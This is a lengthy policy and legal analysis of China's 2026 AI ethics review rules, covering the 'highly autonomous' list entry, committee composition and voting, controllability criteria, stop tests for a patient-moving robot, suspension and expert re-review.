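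The public opinion entry depends on what a system can do, so a developer cannot avoid it by saying the system has no political purpose. A widely used chatbot or recommendation system could qualify, though many will be exempt from re-review because they are already registered or approved.

### What "highly autonomous" could mean

The entry on highly autonomous decision systems covers systems that have a high degree of autonomy and whose use carries safety or personal health risks. Neither set of measures defines these conditions. MIIT's official explanation of April 2026, Zhong Lun's guide, and *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide from the law firm CMS, all repeat the entry without giving an example. The Personal Information Protection Law does define automated decision-making, but in terms of software that assesses individuals, such as their habits, health or credit. That definition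 would leave out driverless cars and factory controllers, the systems the entry most naturally describes.

Zhao Jingwu (2025), a law scholar at Beihang University, finds the same vagueness in the scope, standards and procedure of AI ethics review as a whole. Zhao attributes it to a failure to settle what the review is for, and warns that reviews can become a formality. The list partly supports this criticism, since a committee can avoid a second review by choosing a narrow definition of autonomy.

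The condition about use is the easier of the two. The Chinese text describes systems "aimed at" (面向) risky settings, so the intended use matters more than other possible uses. The application form supports this reading. The 2025 draft, which CSET translated, required applicants to assess the risks of intended use, misuse and abuse, but the final Chinese text requires them to assess only the risks of the expected application. This makes it easier for the developer of a general-purpose system to say that the system isn't aimed at anything dangerous.

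However, 安全, which translators render as "safety", also means "security". A committee could therefore decide that a system for defending a power company's network carries a 安全 risk even if nobody is physically near it. The phrase also ends with 等 ("and so on"), so it could cover other kinds of risk.

China's most developed measure of autonomy is its driving automation scale, which Huanqiu identifies as national standard GB/T 40429-2021. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*, the scale runs from Level 0 (emergency assistance) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must supervise it constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and may prompt the driver to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its permitted area and must bring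 itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong.

MOST attached responsibilities to these levels in an ethics guideline of July 2025. As Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, reports, human drivers are responsible up to Level 2. At Levels 3 and 4, responsibility may lie with the driver, the developer or the manufacturer, depending on the situation. At Level 5, the automated system itself is generally the "primary responsible entity". (This sits badly with the 2021 Ethical Norms, which make humans ultimately responsible.)

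On this scale, Level 4 seems certain to count as "highly autonomous". The standard calls that level "highly automated driving" (高度自动驾驶), which is very close to the list's "highly autonomous" (高度自主). Level 2 should not count, since the driver is still in charge. Level 3 is arguable because the driver may look away but must be ready to take back control. None of this binds an ethics committee, because the guideline deals with responsibility and, in Wang's account, does not mention a threshold for expert re-review.

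Other industries have no scale that a committee can simply borrow. The internet regulator, the planning commission and MIIT issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026, but these are of limited help. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* reports that they define agents as autonomous systems that can perceive, remember, make decisions and carry them out. Since every agent is autonomous under this definition, an agent must do more than meet it to count as highly autonomous.

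One idea from the driving scale, asking who deals with a situation that the machine handles badly, also works for other systems. *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making* (Zhu, 2025), a presentation from Australia's national science agency, distinguishes between applying rules, reasoning, and choosing where the rules don't settle the answer. Together these ideas suggest a working test, under which a system is highly autonomous if it chooses between actions that its designers have not fixed in advance and its choice takes effect before a person has a realistic chance to check it. The measures don't contain this test, so a committee that adopts it should write down its reasons.

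### Six projects

The table applies this test to six development projects. All the classifications are interpretations, since the ministries have given no examples.

| Project | Does it choose and act before a person can check? | Does its intended use carry safety or health risks? | Is it on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi without a driver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver assistance at Level 2 | No, the driver supervises | Yes | No |
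| Surgical robot | Depends on how far the surgeon directs it | Yes | Arguable |
| Advisory diagnosis software | No, if a doctor really decides | Yes | Usually not, but arguable |
| Agent that runs plant equipment | Usually | Usually | Probably, but arguable if its limits are tight |
| General coding agent | Often | Not by design | Probably not, but arguable |

The robotaxi is the clearest case. It chooses when to brake and where to swerve, and no human driver is present to correct it. Zhong Lun's (2025) overview of driverless car regulation describes the choice of whom to protect in an unavoidable crash as a problem of automated decision-making. The company may employ remote staff to help a stuck car, but they couldn't step in during the second before a collision.

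Driver assistance leaves the driver responsible, so it should stay off the list even though a fault could kill someone. It still needs an ordinary ethics review. The case for keeping it off the list is weaker if the company encourages drivers to treat the car as driverless. Gong Ke, a member of the national ethics commission's AI subcommittee, warned in Wang's article that manufacturers may exaggerate what their technology can do. A committee should check both the system's official automation level and how the company plans to describe it to customers.

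Surgical robots vary too much in autonomy to be classified as a group. A robot whose arms copy the movements of a surgeon's hands makes hardly any decisions. A robot that plans and makes an incision by itself belongs on the list. A robot that stitches a wound while the surgeon watches with a foot on a stop pedal is harder to classify. The surgeon can stop it between stitches but perhaps not during one, so its classification would depend on how much damage a single bad stitch could do.

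Diagnostic software that marks suspicious areas on a scan is usually not on the list if a doctor then examines the whole image. If the hospital instead uses the software to clear normal scans so that doctors see only the rest, the software makes the final decision for the patients whose scans it clears, and a missed tumour could go unnoticed for months. That use is a strong candidate for the list, even if the vendor hasn't changed the model.

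An agent that runs a chemical plant may set temperatures and open valves in response to situations its designers did not foresee. Such an agent meets both conditions. The developer could argue otherwise if engineers restrict the agent to a narrow safe range and a separate system shuts the plant down when a reading leaves that range. The agent would still act without approval, but its choices would matter less. A committee could reasonably decide either way, but re-review is safer if a failure could injure people.

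The coding agent may write, test and run programs for hours without supervision, which meets the condition of high autonomy. But a general coding tool isn't aimed at a setting with safety or health risks, so on the natural reading it doesn't meet the other condition and isn't on the list. It would be on the list if the developer built a version to modify the control software of trains or ventilators. It might also be if the agent had access to live systems, since a committee could then read 安全 as "security".

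Zhong Lun sets out factors for deciding which activities belong on the list, including how mature and controllable the technology is, how likely and serious the harm could be, how far it could spread, and who would use the system. These factors are better suited to ministries revising the list than to committees reading it. But when an entry's wording is unclear, a committee can still ask whether a project has the features that led officials to create that entry.

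### "Advisory" systems and merely automated ones

A developer can try to keep a system off the list by having an employee click "approve" on each recommendation and describing the product as advisory. On paper, a human then makes every decision. But a doctor who has to approve 200 scans an hour has 18 seconds for each, and will mostly accept the software's answer. Zhu notes that people may have discretion but "no real choices".

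Even with plenty of time, a person may approve a bad AI recommendation. 王亮 and 刘昱菲 (2026), in a paper on trust between humans and machines, argue that people rely on AI because they expect it to perform well, and that this reliance easily becomes a false sense of safety when they cannot see how the system works.

A committee can test the "advisory" label by asking what happens if the person does nothing. In the triage example, nurses can overrule the system, but its queue takes effect unless one of them objects. This veto gives them much weaker control than a requirement for approval would, so the system may belong on the list. The committee can also ask what the reviewer sees besides the system's answer. Inserting known errors during a trial and counting how many the staff catch is more informative than counting how often they overrule the system, because a low number of overrides could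 mean either that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking.

It is also a mistake to list every automated system. An airbag fires without anyone's approval and can save or injure a person, but it only follows a fixed rule. A loan-scoring model may make decisions with no human involved, and a refusal can do serious harm, but the harm is financial, and the entry refers to safety and personal health. The entry would cover the model only if "and so on" were read generously. Both projects may need an ordinary review if they use AI, but neither clearly belongs on the list.

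Summaries of the rules encourage this mistake when they drop a condition. Geopolitechs' introduction refers to high-risk projects "involving highly automated decision-making" and omits the condition about use, though its translation of the annex includes it. Cisema, a consultancy, presents the list as a set of triggers for health-related AI. But health-related software meets only one of the two conditions. A program that reminds patients to take their pills, for example, is very unlikely to count as highly autonomous.

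When a committee lists a project unnecessarily, the team has to go through a second review and closer monitoring, and experts have less time for riskier projects. If the committee fails to list a system that could hurt people, nobody outside the organisation checks that system. The second mistake is more worrying because the committee usually belongs to the organisation that wants to build the system.

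Article 34 of the 2026 AI Review Measures allows provinces and ministries to write detailed rules, and scientific societies to write guidelines for their own fields. These rules and guidelines could provide more precise definitions. Refining provincial rules is also a task of the May 2026 pilot programme. If provinces define autonomy separately, the same plant agent could need expert re-review in one province but not in another.

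## How an ethics committee reviews, monitors and halts an AI project

Once the leader of an AI project concludes that it needs review, an ethics committee examines the plan, votes on it before the work starts, and checks on the work afterwards. The 2026 AI Review Measures set out most of this procedure, but the rules on the committee's membership and voting are largely in the 2023 Review Measures, so anyone taking a project through review needs both texts.

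### Setting up a committee

Article 7 of the 2023 Review Measures, which CSET translated, requires a committee to have at least seven members, including a chair and deputy chairs. It must include specialists in the relevant science, people with a background in fields such as ethics and law, members of different genders, and members from outside the organisation. In ethnic minority areas, it also needs members who know local conditions. Members serve terms of up to five years and can serve again. For AI, Article 10 of the 2026 measures requires expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

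The measures set no minimum number of outsiders. A company could appoint six of its own employees and one university professor and still comply. The measures also don't specify who chooses the members, so the company's management probably does.

The organisation must give the committee staff, office space and money, and take effective steps to let it work independently. The committee writes its own charter and its own rules on conflicts of interest, and members must withdraw from a case when those rules require it. Neither set of measures defines a conflict of interest. Chongqing's review guide requires members and independent advisers to declare any conflict for each project, with a written record, and a member who has one must withdraw from both the discussion and the decision. A committee should not normally invite an adviser with a conflict, and if it does, it must disclose the conflict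 to the meeting in writing.

Finding experts may be harder than writing rules. In 张帆's *AI与伦理* (2026), Liu Junrong, who heads a humanities and social sciences institute at Guangzhou Medical University, said that ethics committees vary in ability. Liu was talking about medicine, and recommended that a committee facing an unfamiliar technology include specialists among its members or at least hire independent advisers. The 2026 measures let committees consult outside advisers, who have no vote.

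The August 2025 draft of the AI measures required a committee only from organisations with the means to run one. The final text instead refers to the 2023 test of "sensitive" research, so a company can no longer avoid the duty by citing a lack of resources. Article 12 provides a route for organisations without a committee, so Geopolitechs overstates the duty when it describes it as covering every organisation that develops AI.

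### Using a service centre

That route runs through a service centre, which developers who belong to no organisation must also use. Provinces and ministries may set up these centres within existing institutions. Each centre needs full-time staff who can carry out ethics reviews.

The 2023 Review Measures directed applicants without a suitable committee of their own to another organisation's committee, but the 2026 text mentions only service centres. A company in a province with no centre could argue that it can still use another organisation's committee, because the 2023 measures apply where the newer ones have no provision. The counter-argument is that the provision on service centres already covers this point, so the company would be wise to ask its provincial department first.

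A centre may carry out first reviews and expert re-reviews, but Article 11 bars it from doing both for the same project. The 2025 draft, which CSET also translated, had no such ban, so a centre could have checked its own work. A conflict of interest remains because the organisation picks the centre that will judge its project, and the measures have no rules on fees. A centre that depends on commissions has a reason to be lenient with its clients.

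The meeting rules are also less strict for centres than for committees. Article 14 allows a centre to run its reviews "with reference to" the committee rules, so it may be able to use a different number of reviewers or a different voting rule. An applicant should ask for the centre's written procedure before signing a contract.

### The application file

Article 12 requires three things from the project's leader:

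- a plan covering the aims, the institutions and people involved, the funding, the algorithms, the sources of data, the methods of testing, the planned products, and the fields and people they are for
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with measures for monitoring them, a plan for controlling them and a plan for emergencies
- a signed commitment to follow AI ethics and research integrity rules

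The final text is weaker than the draft on misuse but stronger on emergencies, because it adds an emergency plan and monitoring and early warning measures to the draft's list.

A committee may need to ask for more than the 2026 list includes. The 2023 Review Measures require a declaration of conflicts of interest and, for research on people, consent forms, neither of which is on the list. A team that tests a product on patients should expect to supply both.

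The committee then decides whether to accept the application. If documents are missing, it must list all of them in one notice, so that it can't request them one at a time. The time limit for the review starts only when the committee accepts the application, and the measures set no deadline for acceptance, so a slow committee could delay a project for weeks without breaking any rule.

### The meeting and the vote

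Under the general procedure, the chair or a deputy chair leads a meeting of at least five members, in person or online. The committee can require the applicant to attend and explain the plan.

The five members present must include people from the different categories in Article 10, which names AI technology, applications, ethics and law. The 2023 Review Measures instead use the categories in their own Article 7, which include outsiders. The newer text most naturally means that a committee must have an outside member but can meet and vote without one. But Article 10 also incorporates Article 7 by reference, so a cautious committee would make sure at least one outsider is present.

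The 2026 measures don't set the share of votes needed for a decision, so the 2023 rule applies. It requires at least two-thirds of the members present to agree. If five members are present, four must agree.

| Members present | Votes needed for a decision | Votes that can prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |

Because the rule counts everyone present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Attendance can also change the result. If five members split three to two in favour of a project, it fails, but it passes by four to two if a sixth member attends and votes in favour. A committee can prevent people from using attendance to sway the result by fixing the list of attendees before it circulates the file.

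The two-thirds rule applies to refusals as well as approvals, so a three-to-two vote among five members produces no decision. The measures have no procedure for a deadlock or for counting votes when members choose among several outcomes. Chongqing's ballot paper has boxes for approval, approval after necessary changes, and refusal. If three members tick the first box, one the second and one the third, no outcome gets the four votes it needs, although four members want the project to go ahead in some form.

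The 2023 Review Measures allow four outcomes: approval, approval with changes, a new review after changes, and refusal. Article 16 of the 2026 measures lists only approval, a new review after changes, and refusal. Geopolitechs translates the second of these as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text in the Institute of Physics bulletin has 修改后再审, "review again after changes". A team that relied on the translation might make the changes and start work without the second review. The Chinese list ends with 等 ("and so on"), so a committee could perhaps still approve a plan subject to minor changes, but it should put that in writing.

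### Deadlines and appeals

The committee has 30 calendar days after accepting an application to decide. It can extend the time if the case is complex or the file needs additions or corrections. It must announce the new deadline, but the measures don't limit how long the extension can be. If it refuses a project or requires changes, it must give reasons or suggest what to change.

An applicant who disagrees has three working days from receiving the decision to appeal. If the grounds are sufficient, the committee must decide again within seven working days. The 2023 Review Measures set no deadline for either step. The new limits speed up appeals, but three working days is very little time for a team that has to run another test to answer the committee's concerns. A team should therefore prepare its response to likely objections before the meeting.

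Only the applicant can appeal a decision, and the appeal goes to the committee that made it. Nurses who think a committee has approved a dangerous robot cannot appeal, nor can a committee member who was outvoted. They can report a suspected breach to the organisation or the authorities, but a poor judgement isn't necessarily a breach. The appeal procedure can therefore correct an overly strict decision, but there is no equivalent way to challenge an overly lenient one.

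In a public emergency, such as an epidemic, a committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours. If the project also needs expert re-review, the committee should normally finish its part within 36 hours. The 2023 Review Measures forbid anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

### The six criteria

Article 15 of the 2026 measures directs reviewers to six matters:

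- **Human wellbeing:** whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the team has taken steps against bias and the algorithmic exploitation of workers
- **Controllability and trustworthiness:** whether the system is robust, whether users can control it, and whether plans exist for monitoring and emergencies
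- **Transparency and explainability:** whether the team reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and uses effective means to make it easier to explain
- **Traceability of responsibility:** whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models, and whether the staff are qualified
- **Privacy:** whether the team protects private data well enough

The 2025 draft had five criteria. The final text made human wellbeing a separate heading, added privacy, and weakened the criterion on responsibility. The draft, which Xinmin Evening News quoted in Chinese, required logs that could be used to locate the faulty stage precisely and identify the person responsible. The final text requires the logs to support tracing and management throughout, but no longer requires that they identify a person. This affects human control because it is hard to correct a system when nobody knows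 whose part of it failed.

### What controllability requires

Under Article 15(3), reviewers check whether the team can ensure that the system is robust, meaning that it keeps working properly in open environments, in extreme situations and when something interferes with it. They also check whether the team can ensure that users are able to control, guide and intervene in the system's basic operation, and whether it has plans for continuous monitoring and for handling emergencies.

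The newer criterion is much more specific than the 2023 Review Measures. Article 15(5) of those measures requires the design, implementation and application of algorithms to follow principles that include reliability and controllability, but it doesn't explain what makes a system controllable. It does call for reasonable emergency plans and for full and appropriate protection of users' rights and interests, which the newer criterion doesn't mention.

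The 2023 standards probably still count. In its official explanation, MIIT listed the six criteria and added that reviewers should check whether the plans for controlling risks and handling emergencies are appropriate and workable. That requirement comes from the 2023 text but isn't in Article 15 of the 2026 measures. A committee that approves an emergency plan simply because one exists would therefore fall short of what MIIT expects.

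The draft was slightly stricter on this point because it required a team to be able to take timely remedial measures in an emergency, while the final text only requires the team to have a plan. A team could satisfy the final wording with an untested plan. The two versions are nearly identical on users' ability to intervene.

The criterion protects "users" (使用者) and, unlike the human control clause, doesn't mention a right to stop the system. A committee can reasonably treat stopping as a form of intervention, and for most machines it would be odd not to. But a developer could argue that users who can change a system's speed, route or settings already control its basic operation, even if only the company's engineers can stop it.

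The Chinese phrase is also ambiguous. In both English translations, it means that users can control the system's basic operation, but it could also mean that users can perform the basic acts of controlling, guiding and intervening in the system. The second reading supports a stop control more strongly, because stopping a machine is one of the most basic acts of control.

### Reviewing a robot that moves patients

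Suppose a company wants to develop a robot that lifts patients out of bed, places them in a wheelchair and takes them to another department. A nurse gives the robot instructions on a tablet, and it plans the lift and the route by itself. The company's ethics committee must decide whether the project plan meets Article 15(3).

The nurse is clearly a user, but the patient may not be, even though the robot is lifting her. The criterion doesn't oblige the company to give her a stop button, but a committee that cares about her safety could ask for one. The company might object that a confused patient could press it halfway through a lift. A well-designed stop would address this by holding her steady and then letting a nurse lower her by hand, because cutting the robot's power might drop her.

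The table sets out evidence that a committee could request. The tests are suggestions, since the measures contain none.

| Part of the criterion | Evidence | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Trials with wet floors, crowded corridors, a lost network connection and a drip line caught on the bed | The team tested only in an empty laboratory |
| Users can control and intervene | A timed stop test with ordinary nurses, and a log of overrides | Only the company's engineers can stop the robot, or it restarts by itself |
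| Continuous monitoring | Named staff who receive alerts on every shift, and a rule for reporting near-falls | Alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads at night |
| Emergency plan | A drill in which the ward moves its patients without the robot | The manual hoist is missing, or few nurses know how to use it |

In the timed stop test, an assessor would create a hazard without warning the nurse and measure how far the robot travels before it halts. Timing should start when the hazard appears, because most of the delay comes before the nurse presses the button. Suppose the robot moves at one metre per second, the nurse takes 1.5 seconds to notice the hazard and press the button, and the robot then slows evenly to a halt in half a second. It travels 1.75 metres in all, 1.5 before the button takes effect and 0.25 while braking. If braking always takes half a second, the robot could move at no more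 than about 0.57 metres per second to stop within one metre. The assessor should repeat the test at several points during a lift, with a weighted dummy in the robot's arms.

The override log would record each time a nurse stopped the robot, changed its route or rejected a lift, why they did so, and what the robot did next. The most useful entries would be those where the override failed or the robot soon returned to its original plan. If most overrides came from one ward or involved one type of patient, the committee would know where to look for a fault. The log could also help meet the criterion on responsibility.

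The ward would run the fallback drill during a busy shift, switching the robot off and moving every waiting patient by other means. A drill on a quiet afternoon with extra staff would show little about whether the ward can manage without the robot. If it can't, nurses will hesitate to stop the robot even when they should, so the stop button will give them less control than it appears to.

The committee reviews the project before the company has built the robot, so it can see a plan for a stop test but no results. It could therefore approve the work in stages, first with dummies, then with healthy volunteers in an empty ward, and then with patients. The team would have to submit its results before each new stage. The measures don't require staged approval, but nothing in them prevents it.

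### Looking for a test or threshold in Chinese standards

The 2026 measures don't prescribe a test of controllability or a passing standard, such as a maximum time for stopping a machine, a minimum number of drills or an acceptable rate of failed overrides. Chongqing's guide repeats the 2023 criterion nearly word for word and adds no test of its own. Its application form covers a project's research risks but has no separate entry for how people would control an AI system.

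In its explanation of the measures, MIIT said that AI ethics standards were incomplete and that companies had few tools, and it presented the chapter on services as a response. The economist Jiang Xiaojuan made a similar complaint in November 2026 at the founding of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, the first national academic body in the field. She argued that ethical positions have principles but lack concrete measures, which makes them hard to put into practice, according to Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026). The society's president, Mei Hong, plans for it to study guidelines and promote standards.

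The guidelines TC260 issued in May 2026 come closest in subject. A draft listed the weakening of human control among five main categories of risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026). But SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) describes the document as a principles-based reference that creates no new rules. A committee could use the guidelines to explain why it wants a stop test, but probably not to decide how many seconds a stop may take.

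Standards for robots are a more promising place to look. 段 and colleagues report that, alongside the ethics measures, MIIT published a 2026 standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body), which addresses physical safety. A standards system usually organises a family of standards, so any figures for stopping distances or forces would be in the individual documents. The company should identify the ones that apply to its robot and include the results in its file. However, a machinery standard would normally cover how fast the brakes work, but not whether an overworked nurse notices the hazard in time.

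Without a common threshold, one committee could accept a stopping distance of two metres and another could insist on half a metre. A committee can make its choice less arbitrary by basing it on the harm it wants to prevent. If beds on the ward stand one metre from the robot's path, the robot should stop in less than one metre. The committee should record this reasoning so that a later reviewer can check it against what happened on the ward.

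### Follow-up after approval

After a project is approved, Article 17 of the 2026 measures requires its leader to promptly identify and report changes in the ethical risks. The committee must also carry out follow-up reviews, normally at least every 12 months, or every six months for projects on the re-review list.

In a follow-up review under the 2023 Review Measures, the committee checks whether the team is following its plan, whether it has put its safeguards in place, and whether anything has changed that could affect the risks or the people taking part. It can require the project leader to hand over documents. If the plan or outside conditions change in a way that may alter the risks, the committee must weigh the risks and benefits again and advise whether the project should continue. It may also need to repeat the whole review.

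Twelve months is a long time in software development. The company might update the robot's control model every few weeks, and any update could change how firmly it grips a patient. The measures don't specify whether an update counts as a change in risk, so the decision to report it lies mainly with the leader, who has an interest in avoiding delay. A committee can reduce this discretion by listing events that the team must report. For the ward robot, the list could include:

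- any update that affects lifting or braking
- any fall or near-fall
- any failed attempt to stop the robot
- a move to a new kind of ward, such as one for patients with dementia

How long the monitoring lasts is less clear. Geopolitechs compares the system to the continuing regulation of pharmaceuticals or medical research. Medical research is the better comparison because the committee monitors a project, and projects end. Once the company has finished developing the robot and sold it to 50 hospitals, the measures don't clearly require its committee to keep monitoring those robots. The committee would be involved again if the company began new development work, such as a major update.

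Follow-up depends heavily on the researchers. In 张帆's article, Liu Junrong argued that they must actually carry out the approved plan and that formal compliance is not enough. A committee that only reads annual reports would find it hard to tell whether they are doing so. For a hospital robot, for example, it could instead visit the ward and ask a nurse to stop the machine.

### Halting the project and switching off the robot

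If a follow-up review finds a serious problem, the committee can suspend or end the research or development activity (科技活动). The human control clause covers only suspension, and it concerns the AI system itself.

Stopping a robot is separate from suspending the project that develops it. A nurse who presses the stop button because a patient is in pain halts the robot, but the project continues. If the committee suspends the project, the company must stop its development work, but a robot in a hospital will keep moving until somebody switches it off. The committee has no password or remote switch to do this, and the measures don't require the company to provide one. They also don't specify what should happen to systems already in use.

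A committee is also too slow to stop a project in an emergency. It would normally have to call a meeting, gather at least five members and vote. The two-thirds rule for review decisions, which makes risky projects harder to approve, presumably applies to suspensions too, so with five members present, two could keep a project running against the wishes of the other three. Chongqing's decision form supports this reading, because it counts votes for ending or suspending approved research in the same table as votes for approval.

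The organisation can settle much of this in advance. The committee's charter could let the chair alone order a short suspension, subject to a vote within a few days. The approval could state that any suspension covers all trial robots, name the person who must switch them off, and set a time limit. For the ward robot, the instruction should let a lift in progress finish safely and tell staff to bring out the manual hoists.

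The measures don't set conditions for lifting a suspension, although a new ethics review is an option when the risks have changed. The committee should state what the team must show before work resumes, such as that it has fixed the fault and successfully repeated the stop test. Otherwise, the project may restart because of pressure to meet a launch date.

### When an organisation reviews itself

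The main objection to this system is that organisations review their own projects. The company that hopes to sell the ward robot sets up the committee, pays its staff and probably chooses its members. An employee on the committee may have to vote against a product that the chief executive has already announced. Most people can guess which answer their employer would like, so the company can influence the vote without bribes or threats.

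Self-review is practical because people inside the company understand the robot, can question its engineers and can follow the work from month to month. A ministry could hardly do this for every AI project in China. Self-review also makes it harder for a company to blame someone else for a bad decision. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, 周维佳, 孙悦 and 周吉银 (2024) say one strength of the 2023 Review Measures is that they clearly identify the organisations responsible.

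The rules include several safeguards. The committee must include outsiders, members with a conflict of interest must withdraw, and the two-thirds vote prevents a narrow majority from approving a project. The organisation must register the committee on a national platform within 30 days of creating it and submit a report on its work by 31 March each year. Anyone can report a breach, and members who falsify documents, show favouritism or neglect their duties can face penalties. Projects on the re-review list also go to a panel of outside experts. The measures also encourage certification, which would let an outside body check how an organisation manages its reviews.

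These safeguards work better against individual misconduct than against pressure from the organisation. The withdrawal rule can exclude an engineer who designed the robot, but it can't easily exclude everyone whose salary depends on the company, because too few members would be left to hold a meeting. A single outsider among seven members can ask awkward questions but can't block a decision alone, and the 2026 text may not require that person to attend.

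The reports are of limited use to the authorities. Organisations must register individual approvals only for projects on the re-review list, so an ordinary AI project may appear in the annual report only as part of a total. Chongqing's annual form covers the number of projects under each procedure, the number of meetings and training sessions, and the committee's budget. It omits the number of projects the committee refused or suspended, so an official couldn't tell from the form whether the committee reviews projects carefully or approves them all.

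When organisations work together, a weak review at one can affect the others. Article 18 of the 2026 measures allows partners in a joint project to recognise each other's results, so a hospital testing the ward robot could rely on the decision of the company's committee. Liu Junrong accepts this recognition as a way to save time while maintaining quality, but warns that it doesn't mean skipping review. The hospital should at least examine the stop test and the fallback drill itself, because its own patients and nurses bear the risk.

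An organisation that wants its committee to be credible can go beyond the minimum by giving outsiders a majority, letting someone other than the project's managers appoint them, and publishing the number of refusals and suspensions each year. It could also have an outsider schedule and observe the stop test. These steps would make a bad decision much harder to hide, though the organisation would still have an interest in a favourable one.

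## How outside experts re-review high-risk AI projects

Most AI projects can start once the ethics committee approves them. A project on the re-review list must also be reviewed by a panel of outside experts that the government convenes. *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang, 2023) describes this as a "second ethics review" for activities with relatively high risks, and 周维佳 and colleagues say the 2023 Review Measures created the model. Re-review is the main safeguard against organisations approving their own dangerous projects, and its effectiveness depends on what the panel examines and which projects can skip it.

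### From the first approval to the final decision

The panel sees only projects that have passed the committee's first review, so it can correct an approval that was too lenient but not a mistaken refusal.

The organisation, not the project's leader, applies for the expert re-review. Under Article 22 of the 2026 AI Review Measures, enterprises owned by the central government apply to the relevant ministry, as do universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central Party and state bodies. All other organisations apply to the province. The 2023 Review Measures included both routes but did not specify which organisations should use each.

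In a joint project, the lead organisation applies for the re-review. If a private robot company works with a hospital that belongs to a ministry, the choice of leader probably determines which government body convenes the panel. The measures don't regulate that choice, so the partners could pick the route they expect to be easier. The measures also include no procedure for applications from a developer who belongs to no organisation.

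Under Article 27 of the 2023 Review Measures, the file for expert re-review contains the committee's preliminary opinion, the application materials for a first review, and anything else the convening body requests. Even for an AI project, the application materials are those on the 2023 list, so a team may have to give the panel a declaration of conflicts of interest that its own committee never requested. But that list doesn't mention algorithms or testing methods, which the panel would need to judge whether people can control the system. A sensible team would send the documents on both the 2023 and 2026 lists.

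The province or ministry then sets up a panel of specialists with high academic standing in the relevant field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. In the Chinese text, the whole panel must have at least five members, though CSET's translation could be read as requiring five scientists plus the ethicists and lawyers. Members of the committee that approved the project can't serve on the panel. Experts must declare any direct interest in the case and follow the rules on confidentiality and withdrawal.

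The ban doesn't clearly cover an outside adviser whom the committee consulted, because that person isn't a committee member. The rules don't mention competitors either, and in a small field the best specialists may work for one. They also don't require the panel to include someone with experience of operating the kind of system under review.

The panel must either approve or disapprove, and two-thirds of all its experts must support the opinion, which means four on a panel of five. This is stricter than the committee's own rule, which counts only the members present. If one of the five experts is absent, the other four must all agree, and if two are absent, the panel can't reach an opinion. A three-to-two split also produces no opinion, as it does in a committee.

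The panel cannot approve a project with conditions. If the experts support a project but want a better way to stop the system, they can disapprove it, or question the team and hope that it revises the plan before the vote. The committee can help by writing conditions into its preliminary opinion, such as a limit on where the system may operate. The experts would then vote on the project with those conditions.

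After the panel gives its opinion, the committee or service centre decides. Article 24 of the 2026 measures requires it to decide 根据 ("on the basis of") the experts' opinion, which doesn't quite oblige it to agree. But a negative opinion is almost certainly a veto, because under the 2023 Review Measures it is a breach to start a listed project that has not passed expert re-review. After a positive opinion, the committee could still refuse the project, for instance if the experts' questions exposed a problem it had missed.

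An applicant whose project the expert panel rejects has little to gain from an appeal, because the committee that hears it can't replace the experts' opinion with its own. The measures don't mention a second application, so the applicant would probably have to change the plan and start again with a new first review.

### Whether the panel takes a fresh look at human control

Under Article 29 of the 2023 Review Measures, the panel reviews the committee's opinion rather than the project itself. The opinion must be compliant, meaning that it conforms to laws, regulations, national provisions and ethics requirements. It must also be reasonable, meaning that it assesses the potential risks and the safeguards fully and appropriately. The panel can also examine other matters it considers necessary.

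Suppose a company is developing an AI agent to run a chemical plant, and its committee has written that operators can take over at any time. A hurried panel might only confirm that the committee's opinion covers user intervention, that the file contains an emergency plan, and that enough members voted. A more careful panel would ask for the committee's evidence. It might discover that only the agent's designers had tried to take over, in a simulator and with advance warning. The panel could then ask the company to repeat the exercise with ordinary shift operators while the panel watches.

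Article 30 lets the panel work in whatever manner is appropriate and call on the committee and the researchers for explanations. The panel may visit the site, see a demonstration or hold a meeting, but the article doesn't require any of these.

Article 29 requires the outside experts to check the committee's reasoning and evidence. It doesn't require them to review human control afresh or watch a new test. But only confirming that the documents exist seems to fall short of the article, because the experts can't tell whether a risk assessment is adequate without thinking about the risk. If the committee never asked for a takeover test, the experts have to notice that it is missing.

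The compliance test gives the experts some help, because an opinion on an AI project must meet the requirements of the 2026 measures, including the controllability criterion. An opinion that ignores users' ability to intervene is therefore defective, but one that addresses it badly is harder to fault because the criterion has no passing standard.

Under the reasonableness test, the committee's opinion should also take into account the needs of technological development and "the actual situation" of China's science and technology, a phrase that doesn't appear in the criteria for the first review. A panel might use this phrase to justify a stricter judgment, for instance that a technology is still too immature in China to run a plant safely. But the phrase comes immediately after the reference to development needs, and a developer would more naturally use it to ask for leniency. The developer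 might argue, for example, that no Chinese supplier makes a sensor fast enough for a one-second handover, so the panel should accept three seconds.

The better answer is that an accident is just as harmful even if local conditions explain why the safeguard was weak. If a reaction becomes dangerous after two seconds, a three-second handover is too slow wherever the sensor comes from. Article 29 partly supports this answer because it still requires a full assessment of the risks. But it doesn't rank safety above development, so another panel could give the developer's argument more weight.

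Panels reviewing robots can now use an official guideline to examine human control in detail. The AI subcommittee of the national ethics commission wrote it, and MOST published it on 30 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), developers should build in ways for people to intervene and take over, and to pause, adjust or terminate the system when necessary. For highly autonomous robots that keep learning, developers should also set the limits of the machine's authority, specify the points where a person must confirm a decision, and consider whether the learning makes human supervision less effective.

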